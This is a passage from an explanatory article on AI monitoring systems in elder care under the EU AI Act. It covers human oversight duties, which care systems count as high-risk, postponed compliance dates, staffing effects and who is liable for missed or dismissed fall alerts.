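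- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements cover knowledge and much of authority well. They nearly meet the condition about errors, because overseers must be able to detect faults, but Article 14 does not require anyone to tell a night worker about last week's missed fall. It does not mention time either. Even with a clear manual and a stop button, the worker with 30 residents would be unable to check most alerts when they arrive. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support should include enough colleagues, although the Act sets no staffing level.

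*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between makers and deployers. This matters in care homes because a maker can warn staff about over-reliance, but only the home can give them time to question the system's output. A warning is a weak remedy for a tired worker whose rota doesn't allow that time.

### Which elder-care systems are high-risk?

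A system can be high-risk under the Act by two routes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public services. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the product route, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the listed uses. The Commission published both for consultation in May 2026, so details may change. The table applies the Act and both drafts to elder care.

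| System | High-risk? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks people for a council's limited home-care hours | Yes | Annex III, public services |
| Software that sorts emergency calls by urgency | Yes | Annex III, emergency services |
| Software that infers a resident's mood from her voice | Probably | Annex III, emotion recognition |
| Software that rates workers on how fast they answer alerts | Yes | Annex III, employment |
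| Medication decision support | Probably, as a medical device | Annex I |
| AI that shuts off a gas hob | Probably, if built into the appliance | Annex I |
| Smart lock on a resident's door | Possibly | Annex I |
| Fall or bed-exit sensor | Depends on the product | Annex I |

Fall sensors, the most common of these products, are among the hardest to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A fall detector could well fit this definition, but its classification also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. A sensor sold as a medical device may need one, depending on its risk class. Makers of ordinary radio equipment can generally assess its electrical and physical safety themselves.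 Two similar sensors could therefore be classified differently.

The maker's description also matters, since the Commission looks for a product's intended purpose in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A company that calls its device a comfort product to avoid the stricter rules may still face them if a failure would put residents in danger. Under the draft guidelines, most smart home appliances fall outside the high-risk class, but smart door locks may be an exception, especially where children or vulnerable people use them.

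Telecare call centres are another borderline case. The draft relies on a definition of emergency communication that covers contact with centres run by a public authority or recognised by the state. Software that ranks calls in these centres is high-risk, even if a person decides whom to help first. Similar software may fall outside the category in a private centre that phones a relative, although a mistake there could delay help after a fall just as long.

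The employment rule could affect alert systems in a way that homes don't expect, because many systems record how quickly staff respond. If a home uses AI to rate workers on these times, the system is high-risk, but a system used only for safety is not covered by this rule. Sending an alert to the nearest free nurse should generally be acceptable, while sending it to the nurse with the best record of quick responses would count as allocating work by personal behaviour. This matters to staff because a worker who knows that the software is timing her has less freedom to stop and question it.

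The July amendment moved machinery, including robots, out of the main part of the Act's product list. The Commission must instead add requirements that match the Act's to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that blocks a resident's way may therefore have to allow human oversight under the machinery rules rather than the Act.

### Later dates and older products

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

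Many devices will be exempt from the rules for much longer. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A home that buys a high-risk lamp in 2030 could therefore get one that has never had to comply with Article 14. Makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Buyers who want the protection earlier will have to ask for it in the contract.

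Makers and deployers of any AI system a home uses at work, whatever its risk class, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. These measures must take into account the people on whom the system is used. The July amendment clarified that makers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A home could meet this duty by showing night staff which falls its sensors miss. The Act does not require such training for the daughter, because she is not the home's employee and private use does not make her a deployer.

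### When software may advise but not decide

American operators have reached a similar position through company policy. Priority Life Care allows AI to inform care decisions but not make them. Senior Housing News reports that Distinctive Living keeps clinical and employment decisions under qualified human oversight and requires staff to review AI-generated work. At Solera, care staff and supervisors remain responsible for medication management, regardless of what its cameras might one day detect. These policies are at an early stage. Priority Life Care has not yet formalised its own, and Distinctive Living has no predictive AI in operation across its homes.

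The rule is sound, but it can hide how much the software has already decided. If the system sends no alert, the worker has no advice to accept or reject. If it ranks six residents by urgency, she may well start at the top of the list. European law does not exempt a system because a person is involved, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the person's role does not affect whether the system is high-risk. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

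The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a home-sensor programme in Medway, Kent, in which the council-owned company Kyndi works with the start-up Circadacare to install smart bulbs that track sound, movement, light, temperature and humidity. Staff first visit the person, show them the equipment and explain who will see the information. The software then learns what is normal for that person, so a chronic cough doesn't trigger an alert, but an increase in coughing at night does.

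Kyndi's Rob Kennedy described the arrangement this way: "AI surfaces it, and a human then decides what it means." Some alerts go out at once, and others reach carers in a morning summary. The team chose to accept more false alerts to miss fewer real problems, and worked out with carers how many alerts they could tolerate, at what times and in what form. In one case, the system picked up sounds of distress late at night, and a carer went and found the woman leaning out of bed to reach a television remote she had dropped. In another home, the heating went down by day and up at night, which caused alerts until the team recognised this as the household's habit.

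This arrangement meets several of the conditions for oversight, since carers help to set the alerts and visit the person, and the models are fairly easy to interpret. The account doesn't include how many alerts led to visits, how many visits were unnecessary or what the sensors missed, so it can't show how well the arrangement works. The system may also become harder to oversee, because Circadacare wants to use the data to follow the progress of dementia between clinic appointments. Carers can't check a dementia score by looking into a room, the way they can check whether a woman is falling out of bed.

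Medway's deputy leader, Teresa Murray, criticises the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England, for not assessing how they use monitoring technology. She wants inspectors to encourage its adoption. Inspectors would protect residents better by asking night staff what the sensors miss and what they do when they think the sensors are wrong.

### Does monitoring replace staff?

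Sensors can replace some of the checks that staff make on residents. In a home with 60 residents, checking each one four times a night for two minutes takes eight hours of staff time. Halving the checks would save four hours, and answering 15 alerts at five minutes each would take an hour and a quarter, so the home would gain nearly three hours a night. Staff could spend that time with residents who are awake, or the manager could use it to justify removing a post.

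Those choices affect oversight very differently. Sensors can't lift a resident, calm her or help her to the toilet, and one worker can't answer two alerts at once. A home that removes the second night worker also leaves no one with time to check whether the system is right. Alerts in the South Australian pilot created more work than staff could do, which is a reason not to count savings in advance.

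Since 2024, Japan has allowed certain private care homes that normally need one nurse or care worker for every three residents to apply for a minimum of 0.9 for every three if they use monitoring devices and other technology and reorganise the work. For 60 residents, the minimum drops from 20 full-time posts to 18. A home must first try out the arrangement and show that care has not suffered and that the burden on staff has eased. It is right to require a trial before staffing is cut, but a home that wants to save two salaries is not neutral when it checks its own results. A comparison with similar homes that kept their staff would be more convincing, particularly if it covered missed falls, waiting times and residents' sleep.

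Solera is developing a scheduling tool that would match staffing to the amount of care residents need instead of using a fixed ratio. The tool could add workers where residents are frailest, but it could also cut staff if care plans understate residents' needs, so care workers should be able to challenge its estimates.

### Who answers for a missed or dismissed alert?

Article 14 sets out how people must be able to oversee a system. It doesn't cover who pays compensation when somebody is hurt, which depends mostly on national law and the contracts between the parties. The four conditions still help to divide responsibility fairly, because people should answer for what they had a real chance to prevent.

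If the 84-year-old woman falls and the sensor sends no alert, the worker has done nothing wrong as long as she followed the home's routine and had no other sign of trouble. The maker may be responsible if the product was defective or if the company concealed its limits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A single missed fall may not prove a defect, since a detector with a stated sensitivity of 95 percent will miss about one fall in 20. If the home knew this figure and stopped its night checks anyway, it bears much of the responsibility.

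Suppose instead that the alert arrives and the worker dismisses it. She should answer for that if she couldn't be bothered to get up, but if she was holding another resident upright in the bathroom, the home should answer for leaving her alone with 30 people. Even when the worker is at fault, her employer is often legally responsible for her negligence. Distinctive Living's chief executive expects people whose names are on a decision to "own the outcome". This is fair to a manager who chose the system and set the rota, but much less fair to a worker who had a few seconds to decide and had found nothing wrong after the previous 50 alerts.

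A call centre should be responsible for departing from its agreed procedure, and whoever wrote the procedure should be responsible if following it caused the harm. For example, if an operator rings twice, gets no reply and closes the case as instructed, and somebody is left lying on the floor, responsibility should fall on whoever wrote the procedure, not on the operator.

It is easy to blame relatives unfairly when an alert goes unanswered. A daughter who sleeps through one at two in the morning may feel guilty for years, but agreeing to install an app is not agreeing to be on duty every night. Her legal position may depend on what care she had undertaken to provide. The supplier, or the council that arranged the service, should have asked her in advance which hours she could cover and who would be called when she didn't answer. If she promised to respond and then turned off her phone without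 telling anyone, she bears some responsibility too. Her mother should also know which hours nobody is covering, because she may be counting on somebody to come.
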